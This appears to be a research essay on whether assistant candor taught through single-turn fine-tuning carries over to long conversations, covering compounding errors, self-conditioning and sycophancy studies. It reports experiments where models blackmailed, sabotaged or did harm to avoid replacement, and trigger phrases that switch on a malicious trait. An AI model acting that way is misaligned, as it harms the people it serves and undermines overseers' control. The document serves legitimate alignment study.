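Rohatgi and colleagues say misspecification is likely when a weak model is trained on a powerful model's output. In the café conversation, a strong author notices that the user has counted takings as profit, works out the missing costs and kindly points out the mistake. A small model that cannot reliably do that reasoning cannot represent the policy "correct the user exactly when the user is wrong". It might learn to sound candid, but correct people who were right or miss errors. A student model of any size has a similar problem if the author looked things up while writing and the student cannot.

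Reasoning tasks provide some evidence of this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students do not consistently benefit from long reasoning written by strong teachers and do better with shorter reasoning from smaller teachers.

A large distance from the expert is not always harmful, however. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. On competition mathematics problems, their distributions of answer length alone differed by 30%, but their performance differed by only about 5.5 percentage points. A student could likewise be as candid as a candid author while using quite different words.

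### Does correcting the student as it acts help?

In the older theory, having the expert label the states the student reaches, as DAgger does, was a clear advantage whenever the expert could recover easily from mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that this advantage does not always hold. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which recovery is easy, yet every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times $H/n$.

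Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the right response to a bad first action is simple. An interactive student can learn that response without learning to imitate the first action. In another example, the student deliberately visits a state that the expert never enters, and what the expert would do there reveals which policy the expert is following.

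The comparison also depends on how we count the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labeled states. In their method, the expert labels just one state from each episode that the student generates. For a deterministic expert that the student can represent, this method has a better guarantee than behavior cloning if an interactive label takes much less than $R/\mu$ times as much work as one step of an ordinary demonstration. Here $\mu$ is the same quantity as $u$ in the bound of Ross and colleagues. If a 40-turn conversation has one point at stake per turn and $\mu$ is 1, $R/\mu$ is 40. On several simulated-robot tasks, their method matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels.

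Zhang and colleagues argue that, for language models, the main question is whether the student can represent the expert. They tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the expert supplies the probability it would have given that answer. They first used reinforcement learning to turn each base model into an expert that a student starting from the same base model could certainly represent. These students matched their experts through ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic and mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation brought no further gain. Students fine-tuned on worked solutions or on answers from a much stronger model fell well short. These sources differ from the students in style as well as ability, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misspecification.

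Zhang and colleagues also prove that misspecification can hurt even when the horizon is one. Suppose the expert who wrote the café examples usually corrects the profit figure with a calculation the student cannot do, and in only one example in a hundred asks whether the user has subtracted the rent. The student is able to ask that question, but in the worst case it needs about a hundred times as much data to learn that it should. If the student can interact with the expert, it can try the question and learn that the expert considers it a plausible reply.

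This works only if the expert's probabilities favor the good replies that the student can give. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The small model's score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher, but only to 27.1% with the other.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, think misspecification cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen gains from on-policy distillation when teacher and student share an architecture. They propose that experts make random mistakes. Suppose each of the expert's actions has a chance $\eta$ of being replaced by noise, and we want the student to match the expert at its best without copying the slips. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs is proportional to

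$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

For 40 turns, this factor is about 9 if the expert slips on 5% of turns, and about 12,000 if it slips on 20%. At the 20% rate, only about one 40-turn conversation in 7,500 would be free of mistakes. If the expert instead answers at each state the student reaches, the expert's earlier slips do not spoil the next question. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed then grows only polynomially with the horizon.

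Their experiments show that interaction with the expert is not enough on its own. They trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. They corrupted the expert's tokens at a rate of 20% until the first error, and corrupted every token after it. Behavior cloning learned nothing. Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing, even after more than a million queries to the expert. A variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most probable token during training reached perfect accuracy. When the expert was not corrupted, behavior cloning learned fastest.

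Liu and colleagues found a different weakness in common interactive methods. They built a two-step example in which a bad policy often visits a situation that a good policy handles poorly but would rarely enter. The good policy looks worse when judged on the bad policy's episodes, so training keeps the bad one. They also prove that learning from the teacher's episodes can be as efficient as learning from the student's, if the teacher supplies its probabilities and the learner uses a suitable algorithm. The constants in their guarantees may grow with the horizon.

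### The demonstrations have to be long enough

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also requires the users in the demonstrations to behave like those the assistant will meet. The user terms drop out of the training objective, but the Hellinger distance compares the student and the expert in conversation with the same users. If real users resist correction more than the recorded users did, the bound no longer applies to their conversations.

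The assumption that matters most for chatbots is that each of the $n$ demonstrations is a complete episode of $H$ steps, written by the expert from beginning to end. The guarantee therefore covers 40-turn conversations only if the demonstrations are 40 turns long. If the 5,000 demonstrations are single exchanges, $H$ is 1 and the squared distance of 0.02 applies only to first replies. The theorem then sets no limit on how far the student may depart from the expert from turn 2 onward.

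## What changes when every training example is a single exchange?

When every training example is a single exchange, training covers only first replies. The same network also generates the later replies, so training changes those too, in ways that depend on how the network generalizes.

### The coverage factor

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, put a number on a similar gap. They trained language models on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and tested them on tasks that chain many operations together. Let $q(c)$ be the share of training examples with context $c$, where a context is the information that determines the correct next step. Let $\mu_t(c)$ be how often $c$ comes up at step $t$ of a longer task if the model has made no mistake so far. The coverage factor over $T$ steps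 is

$$C_T = \max_c \frac{\mu_1(c) + \ldots + \mu_T(c)}{q(c)}$$

$C_T$ is a context's frequency in use, added up over the steps of the task, divided by its frequency in training, for whichever context training covers worst. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, we add up the chances of a first mistake at each step. If the model's error rate on the training contexts is $\epsilon$, this sum is at most $C_T\,\epsilon$, and so is the model's chance of failing the long task.

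We can apply this to the café conversation by analogy. Suppose the authored prompts contain every kind of situation in the same proportions as the conversation. Then $C_{40}$ is 40, and a 1% error rate on those prompts limits the chance of leaving character at some point in 40 turns to at most 40%. Now suppose the user sounds hurt on 10% of turns, but in only 1% of the authored prompts. Then $C_{40}$ rises to $40 \times 0.10 / 0.01 = 400$ and the bound rises to 400%, so it no longer limits the probability. The assistant could flatter the user every time they sound hurt and still have an error rate of only 1% on the authored prompts.

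For a context that never occurs in training, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. He and colleagues point out that some of their longer tasks contain such contexts, so even perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing about the whole task. In a dataset of single exchanges, every history that contains an earlier assistant reply is such a context. Because $\mu_t$ assumes no earlier mistakes, the mismatch with training begins at turn 2 even if the first reply was perfect. A student trained on whole conversations encounters only familiar histories until its first mistake.

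Taken literally, this argument proves too much, because an opening message that nobody has typed before also has a training frequency of zero, and chatbots answer such messages all the time. The factor is only informative once we group histories into kinds. For list operations the grouping is obvious, since the result of inserting a 4 at position 2 depends on the current list, not on how it came about. Parts of the café conversation work the same way. "We took nine thousand last month, so that's nine thousand profit" could open a conversation or arrive at turn 9, and the candid reply would be much the same. But "So you agree I was right about the profit?" only makes sense later in the conversation. We can't tell from the theory whether a network treats a late turn as a familiar kind of situation.

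In the list experiments, training on single steps often didn't carry over to longer tasks. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters. When the long task repeated a single operation, practice on that operation alone brought only marginal gains. When the task mixed insertions and deletions, practice on single operations helped little or not at all. In a task whose separate branches had to come together at the end, the model was almost perfect on single steps but fell to nearly zero on the longer tasks. Training on whole tasks improved performance on the longer tasks and mostly preserved or improved it on single steps. Early errors matter less in conversation, because a candid reply at turn 9 rarely depends on every detail of the previous eight turns, whereas one wrong list entry ruins the final answer.

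Single-exchange data also don't fit neatly into any of the three cases that Spencer and colleagues distinguish. Even a student that copies the expert perfectly, as in their easy case, leaves the recorded states as soon as the user writes a second message. If we count only the recorded states, the ratio of how often a second-turn state occurs in use to how often it occurs in training is infinite, as in their hard case. But in the hard case, the missing states are ones that the expert never visits. Whoever wrote the café examples could easily have written a second reply, but the recording stopped after the first. For the intermediate case, where the ratio is finite, they propose correcting for the shift with a simulator and the existing demonstrations. That can't help here, because there are no second turns to give more weight to.

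### What is unfamiliar about turn 9?

By turn 9, the history contains eight of the assistant's own replies. Suppose that at turn 3 it called the user's budget "broadly sensible", and now it notices that the budget leaves out the rent. A candid expert would take back the earlier remark, but single-exchange examples don't show how to do that because they contain no earlier remarks by the assistant. Its own replies are also the only unfamiliar material through which an error can lead to more errors.

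The user's messages are different too. An authored prompt has to make sense on its own, so it usually sets out a situation and asks a question. Later messages react to what came before, as in "You said that already, and I still think it's profit." Such messages would be unfamiliar to the model even if an expert had written every earlier reply. One failure with no single-turn equivalent, according to Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, is changing one's mind when the user pushes back.

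Tests that check only first replies can therefore miss many failures. In *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight chatbots for flattery and undue agreement, 94% of the failures that the graders cited came after the first reply. This is weak evidence that the risk per turn rises, because a conversation has only one first reply. If a conversation had ten replies, all equally risky, 90% of the failures would come after the first.

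Length and format can cause trouble on their own. At turn 9 the assistant's input is a transcript of 17 messages, with markers showing who wrote each one. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of format by giving three models the same history both as separate messages with the models' usual markers and as a single user message. The models scored about 6–8% higher at calling software tools correctly when the messages were separate.

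Most experiments change several of these things at once. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), scores fell by at least 31% when the user revealed a task over several messages instead of in one. The facts were the same, but the models also had to reply between messages, so their own premature answers may have caused part of the drop.

Those two experiments measured skill, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that format also affects dispositions. They added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied background instructions to chat exercises meant to teach harmlessness, while keeping the user's requests the same. Training on the altered exercises improved the model's behavior somewhat faster in tests where it worked as an agent and had a chance to act unethically.

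### Why a disposition might carry over anyway

A pre-trained model has been trained on a vast number of conversations, so fine-tuning doesn't have to teach it what a second turn is. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Pre-training could also help keep the model's character consistent. People who are candid at the start of a conversation are usually candid later, in life and in written dialogue. If the fine-tuning examples lead the model to write as a candid adviser would, what it learned about such people in pre-training could keep it candid in later turns.

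There is some evidence that models learn characters in this way. In *Story Imprinting*, assistants trained on stories about characters with opposing habits took on the habits of the character who more closely resembled an assistant. The researchers also tested first replies to see whether the effect required several earlier assistant-like turns. It appeared there too, but at a lower rate than in longer conversations. A habit tied to first replies would have been more common there, although longer conversations also offer more chances to provoke the behavior.

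Kutasov and colleagues found transfer to situations less like the training data. They put a model in charge of a fictional task with an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. Training it instead on chat transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice reduced the rate to about 1%. The quality of the replies mattered a lot. The rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit the company's written principles. The scenarios closest to the test should have worked best if the model had only learned which reply goes with which prompt.

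The most direct evidence about later turns comes from Google DeepMind, which trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn examples of good advice. In one multi-turn test, the model played a therapist to another model playing a client with escalating delusions. In another, an auditor had five turns to make the model violate a particular trait and could change tactics before each turn. The single-turn examples brought mild to significant improvements on all the alignment tests. But they were mixed into Gemini's ordinary fine-tuning data, which may have taught the model how to handle long conversations. The result is therefore encouraging for developers who add single-turn candor examples to a large existing mixture, but less informative about models fine-tuned on such examples alone.

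### Why it might not

The rules "be candid" and "be candid in the first reply" fit single-exchange data equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that when examples are ambiguous, the values a model learns from them can depend on its earlier training. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

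In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues placed models in long tasks as a company's email agent, where they could do harm to avoid being replaced. Single-turn demonstrations with written reasoning transferred unevenly when used alone, lowering the rate of harmful behavior from 68% to 48% in one model and from 54% to 14% in another. When the models first read documents explaining the intended character and the reasons for it, the rates fell to 5% and 7%.

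Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when training covers a situation poorly, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. They found, for example, that their model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. At turn 30, the café assistant might fall back on the ordinary manner of a supportive friend, or on whatever an earlier round of chatbot training taught it, neither of which is necessarily candid.

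The kind of difference between training and use also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments that taught models to give harmful responses in one subject and one type of task. The bad behavior spread fairly evenly to other subjects but less evenly to other types of task, and it was usually strongest where the task matched. A model trained to be a bad tutor was much worse as a tutor, whatever the subject, than a model trained to give bad critiques. Candor learned from medical questions may therefore carry over easily to questions about cafés. It's less clear that it would carry over from answering a question to defending the answer, because that is more like a change of task.

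Single exchanges can also teach a model to apply a behavior too broadly. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, a candor dataset in which every user is wrong about something could produce an assistant that finds fault on all 40 turns of a conversation, even though a candid expert would have nothing to correct on most of them.

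### Thirty dialogues

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pre-trained model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 single exchanges, most of them from online forums. They held ten live conversations with the resulting model, LIMA, and graded every reply. LIMA often referred sensibly to earlier turns, although none of its fine-tuning examples had an earlier turn. But in six of the ten conversations, it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges. Overall, it failed on 15 of 42 turns (36%), compared with 12% of 50 separate single-turn prompts.

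In one of the published conversations, LIMA seems to answer later messages as if each were the first. The user asks where a scientist with a new time machine would go first, and LIMA describes the Moon landing. When asked to turn this into a fictional essay, LIMA repeats its answer almost word for word and adds a paragraph about the machine being unreliable. When the user complains that the landing is missing, LIMA begins with the same sentences.

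Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples and trained a new version from the same pretrained model. They wrote ten of the dialogues themselves and adapted the others from comment threads. In ten conversations based on the same prompts, the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. The share of replies graded excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so that ability must have come mostly from pre-training, as the transfer argument claims. But training on 1,000 single exchanges had not been enough to make the model use it reliably.

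The grades measured whether LIMA followed instructions, so they are weak evidence of candor or calm. Ten conversations are also a small sample, and the failures within one conversation probably had related causes. The totals do not show whether one failure made the next more likely.

### Does adding a second turn help?

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with Olmo 3, an open model fine-tuned mainly on single exchanges. Their test puts a self-contained request at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns on related subjects. Another model judges the reply against GPT-4's answer to the same request without the earlier conversation. Since the request makes sense without that history, a lower score than on the ordinary single-turn test suggests that the history made the reply worse.

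One experiment trained the model on about 10,000 additional synthetic conversations, cut to at most one, two, four or eight user turns in separate runs. The scores are the percentage of comparisons that Olmo won, adjusted for length.

| Additional fine-tuning data | Multi-turn test | Single-turn test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 23.9 | −13.9 |
| One turn | 16.9 | 25.5 | −8.6 |
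| Up to two turns | 20.7 | 22.7 | −2.0 |
| Up to four turns | 21.3 | 25.3 | −4.0 |
| Up to eight turns | 20.7 | 25.6 | −4.9 |

Training on extra single exchanges improved scores on the multi-turn test, but adding a second turn to the training examples closed most of the remaining gap. Longer conversations brought no clear further improvement, though each result comes from a single run and differences of a few points may be chance. The extra data also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following by several points.

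The contrast was sharper in preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Adding single exchanges at this stage raised the single-turn score from 42.8 to 50.1, but the multi-turn score only from 37.4 to 38.6.

GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies in this test, so Olmo's own mistakes could not feed back into the conversation. Olmo's scores still fell as conversations got longer, which is covariate shift without compounding, and training on multi-turn data made the decline less steep. When Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's replies with those of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, scores changed by two points or less. This suggests that moderately worse earlier replies do little harm to the quality of the next one. Flattering replies may do more harm, because they set an example of how the assistant behaves.

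In the tool-calling study by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, training on multi-turn examples lowered the score on a multi-turn test more than training on single-turn examples did. The starting model scored 22.7. It scored 20.2 after training on about 700 single-turn examples and 15.9 after training on the same number of multi-turn examples. Each figure again comes from one training run. They suggest that the recorded conversations were noisy, because errors built up over the steps and some early decisions passed as correct but caused trouble later. If their explanation is right, adding second turns to a candor dataset will help only if the replies in them are worth copying.

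### When another model wrote the first reply

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested models' character on a second turn. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to take on each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and candid ones.

Training had two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model was given a description of the persona and answered prompts, while the small model answered the same prompts without the description. The small model was then trained to favor the larger model's replies over its own. This is preference tuning rather than pure behavior cloning, but it also taught the persona through individual replies. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, then trained on all of them.

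In the test, the original model, which had no persona training, answered each of 500 prompts. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model gave the second reply. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 personas the trained model was using in that reply. The F1 score combines how often the classifier was right when it named a persona with the share of that persona's replies it found. A perfect score is 1.

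| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With reflections and self-conversations added | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, the models usually wrote a recognizable second reply, but they more often slipped back into the style of the generic assistant that had written the first. The additional training reduced this considerably. We can't tell which part of the training helped, because it added longer conversations, text written by the model itself and explicit descriptions of the character all at once.

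The score measures whether a persona is recognizable, not whether it behaves well. A classifier might identify the candid assistant by its phrasing even when its reply leaves out an unwelcome truth. A score of 0.79 also doesn't mean that 79% of the replies were in character.

The test cannot detect compounding, because that requires at least two consecutive replies from the trained model, and the model writes only one per conversation. The experimenters put an out-of-character reply into every conversation and looked at the next turn. This gives a rough idea of how readily a model returns to character immediately. It does not show how often the model would leave character by itself, or whether a model still out of character at turn 2 would recover by turn 3.

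## Does one out-of-character reply make the next more likely?

When researchers insert mistakes into a language model's earlier replies, its later replies usually get worse. Most of these experiments measure accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic, and the few that measure something closer to character have more mixed results.

In the two-state chain, errors compound only if the chance of a bad reply is higher after a bad reply ($1-r$) than after a good one ($s$).

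### Copying a pattern

Language models tend to continue patterns in their input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the more often a sentence appears in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again. In its own study, small models working as agents often repeated a software command that had just failed. The wording of the failed command caused the repetition, not the error message that followed it.

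Models can also repeat a pattern that isn't a mistake. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from real users 50 times each and got about 49 different answers per question. When the conversation already contained one of its answers five times, another 50 attempts produced only about 8 different answers. The number of different answers from GPT-4.1 barely changed in the same test, so this tendency is much stronger in some models than in others.

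An old error can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), experimenters had a model keep a running count during a long task and added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number until the task ended, up to 100 steps later. When it also received an exact reminder of the correct count, it returned to that count within two steps every time. The café assistant might similarly keep treating nine thousand in takings as profit because it said so at turn 9.

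### Evidence about who is speaking

A model can also treat its own replies as evidence about things it does not know. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings don't show what the expert knew, so when the model has to choose, it can only pick at random. In the recordings, the opened box always held the prize. So once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the true chance is one half.

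Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. The model's belief about the hidden fact is then

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The expert's choice of action reveals $\theta$, so the correct calculation includes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ for actions the expert took. It omits this factor for actions the model took without knowing $\theta$, since they reveal nothing about $\theta$.

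A candid expert who had seen the café's accounts would congratulate the owner only if the profit were real. If the assistant congratulates the owner by mistake, it may treat its own congratulations as evidence that the profit is real, and also that the speaker in this conversation is a flatterer.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model assigns a 95% probability to the speaker being a candid adviser, who flatters on 2% of turns, and a 5% probability to the speaker being a flatterer, who flatters on 60%. The chance that the first reply is flattering is then 4.9%. If it is, the probability that the speaker is a flatterer rises to 61%, and the chance that the next reply also flatters rises to 38%. If the first reply is candid, the chance that the next one flatters falls to 3.2%. If the model didn't use its earlier replies as evidence about the speaker, the chance would stay at 4.9%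 in both cases.

The effect is much weaker when the model is almost certain who is speaking. If the flatterer's initial probability is 0.1% instead of 5%, one flattering reply raises the chance of another only from 2.1% to 3.7%. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that the problem largely disappears when the model's input already identifies the hidden fact. Thorough fine-tuning on candid examples could therefore limit the damage from a slip. But if every example is a single exchange, none shows a candid speaker slipping and then being candid again.

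*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models have something like this hidden speaker. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on replies that showed a trait such as malice or sycophancy, using questions from one field, such as health. The trait also appeared in answers about other fields, such as careers and car repair. In another experiment, they trained models on 500 prompts that contained a trigger phrase, paired with replies that showed the trait, and 500 prompts without the trigger, paired with ordinary replies. The trait then barely showed unless the user's message contained the trigger. Something in the context can therefore switch on a learned character, but the researchers did not test whether one of the model's own earlier replies can do the same.

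Flattery would spread differently depending on whether the model copies its earlier replies or infers from them what kind of speaker is talking. A model that only copies would repeat its phrases of praise, mostly on similar subjects. If it instead infers that the speaker is a flatterer, it might also be too lenient about the user's lease, staffing plan and menu, using quite different words.

### Can a model recover by itself?

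Early evidence comes from small models that continued passages of text. Arora and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as the expert. They compared the model's total error on its own text with the total expected from its error rate on human-written text. The total error on its own text grew almost with the square of the length. It exceeded the expected total by 61% when the model always chose its most probable token (greedy decoding) and by 39% when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

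This has the same shape as the worst case but is much smaller. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error expected without compounding, whereas the quadratic bound would allow several hundred times. Loops may have caused much of the excess under greedy decoding, since about 90% of the four-token sequences in that text were repeats, compared with 19% under random sampling.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had earlier found even less accumulation of errors. They trained a model on Wikipedia and asked it to continue either human-written text or text it had written itself. If errors compounded, continuations of the model's own text should have been worse, and the gap should have grown with the length of that text. On automatic measures of quality, those continuations scored only about 1% worse, and the gap did not grow as the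 earlier text went from 20 words to 60. Human raters scored the quality of continuations at 3.74 out of 5 after 20 words of human text and 3.72 after 20 words of the model's own.

They also gave the model human text with the words shuffled. This did more damage, lowering one quality score by 6–10%, but the damage faded as the model wrote further. They called this self-recovery. The two studies are compatible, because this one used much shorter passages and relied mainly on random sampling, which also produced less excess error in GPT-2.

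*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained only on correct text never learns to recover from its own errors. The shuffled-text experiment shows that this claim is too strong for fluency, but it could still be true of character. To recover from shuffled words, a model only has to return to ordinary English, which makes up nearly all of its training text. Flattery is already ordinary English, so it doesn't look like an error.

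### Planting errors in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and state the result, without writing out any reasoning. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong.

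All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3 32B, the best of the seven open models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 had to come from the number of turns. Smaller models showed such a loss, but it almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This effect did not shrink in larger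 models, perhaps because they are better at continuing whatever pattern their input contains.

Reasoning before each answer made a large difference. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the chat software removed the reasoning from the history after each turn. Prompting Gemma 3 models to work step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

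Later experiments confirmed that planted errors lower accuracy, but reasoning did not always prevent this. In multiple-choice tests of three small models, Nam and colleagues found that one planted wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10–42%, depending on the test, and five lowered it by 24–62%. When models answered wrongly after ten planted errors, they chose the planted answer at least 75% of the time, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance among three wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, also lost accuracy when Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers to geometry problems. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a wrong draft made reasoning models less accurate even when the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong. In both papers, the planted error was an attempt at the same problem the model then had to solve. In the running-total task, each turn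 required a new addition, which may be why reasoning helped more there.

These results only partly apply to character. The correct update to a running total doesn't depend on earlier mistakes, but the right reply in a conversation can. For example, an expert who had wrongly congratulated the café owner would need to take it back. So a chatbot can't protect its character by ignoring what it said before, which is what the reasoning models seem to have done with their earlier totals.

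Errors in conversation can also have effects outside the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments had no outside environment that a mistake could change. If we delete the mistaken congratulations from the café transcript, the assistant can no longer copy them, but the owner still believes the café is profitable. Without the record, the assistant may not realize it has something to correct.

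### Closer to character

Nam and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. Without any earlier conversation, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user held the opposite opinion, and to 28% when the conversation showed that opinion as the model's own earlier reply. But these questions had no correct answer, and sticking to an earlier opinion is reasonable in itself. An assistant may be much less likely to stick to a reply that it could recognize as flattery.

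In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, sycophancy and factual errors by asking three open models a series of questions on similar subjects. They used the same kind of two-state chain to describe whether each behavior appeared on each turn. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a behavior appeared right after a turn with it than right after a turn without it. If the previous turn made no difference, the figure would be zero.

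| Behavior | Similar questions in a row | Unrelated questions in a row | Same question, different previous turn (Llama 3.1 8B only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, first question set | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusing, second question set | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Agreeing with a confident user who is wrong | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Failing to agree with an unsure user who is right | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Getting a fact wrong, first question set | 13 | 0 | 3 |
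| Getting a fact wrong, second question set | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Two dangerous questions in a row may each lead to a refusal for the same reason, so we can't conclude from the large refusal figures in the first column that one refusal causes another. The last column removes much of this problem by comparing answers to the same question after different previous turns, and its refusal figures are far smaller. But the conversations also differed in other ways, and Simhi and colleagues say that their work does not strictly demonstrate causality.

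Agreeing with a confident but mistaken user is the behavior closest to flattery in the café. When similar questions came in a row, the three models agreed on 11% of turns after one where they had not agreed, and on 25% of turns after one where they had. In the chain, that is a slip rate of 11% and a recovery rate of 75%. The long-run share of bad turns is then about 13%, only slightly more than the 11% expected if earlier turns made no difference. A slip can therefore more than double the risk on the next turn and still add few bad replies overall, as long as the model usually recovers quickly.

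Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed almost no carryover of this kind (5 and −1 percentage points), but their carryover was 23 and 40 points for failing to agree with an unsure user who was right. Low carryover for one kind of sycophancy therefore does not guarantee low carryover for another.

### Swapping the history

A developer could test for compounding by changing only the assistant's earlier replies. Suppose the developer writes 40 conversations like the one about the café, each with ten user messages. For each of the assistant's first nine turns, the developer prepares a candid reply and a flattering reply of similar length on the same subject. The user's messages have to make sense after either version, so the user can't say "thanks for being honest".

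The tenth message contains a new mistake and makes sense on its own. The café owner might write: "My supplier gives 10% off if I take a year's worth of fresh milk at once, so I've decided to do that." The assistant then writes ten replies to this message after each version of the history. Graders decide whether each reply is in character, without seeing which version came before it. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

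| History before the message about milk | Out-of-character replies out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2% |
| Nine candid replies | 20 | 5% |
| Eight candid replies, then one flattering reply | 48 | 12% |
| Nine flattering replies | 140 | 35% |

The rise from 2% to 5% comes from the longer conversation, since the assistant's earlier replies were all good. A single flattering reply causes the further rise from 5% to 12%. If every bad reply had this effect, the recovery rate would be 88%, and a 40-turn conversation would contain about 2.1 bad replies instead of 2.0. The last row shows that a long run of flattery would be much harder to escape. This assistant would rarely produce such a run by itself, but it might if a user kept pushing for praise.

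The second-turn test by Maiya and colleagues put an out-of-character reply into every conversation, so it had no candid history for comparison. Good controls are also rare in related experiments. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* reports that none of the papers its authors read controlled for the effect of simply adding text to a history, with features such as length and position matched. Using nine earlier replies of matched length in each of the last three rows solves most of this problem.

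The flattering replies would ideally come from the assistant's own past slips, because replies by another writer may affect it differently. Because the user messages are fixed, the test measures only the direct effect of the assistant's words and leaves out how flattery may change what the user says next in a real conversation.

### Why perplexity cannot show the effect

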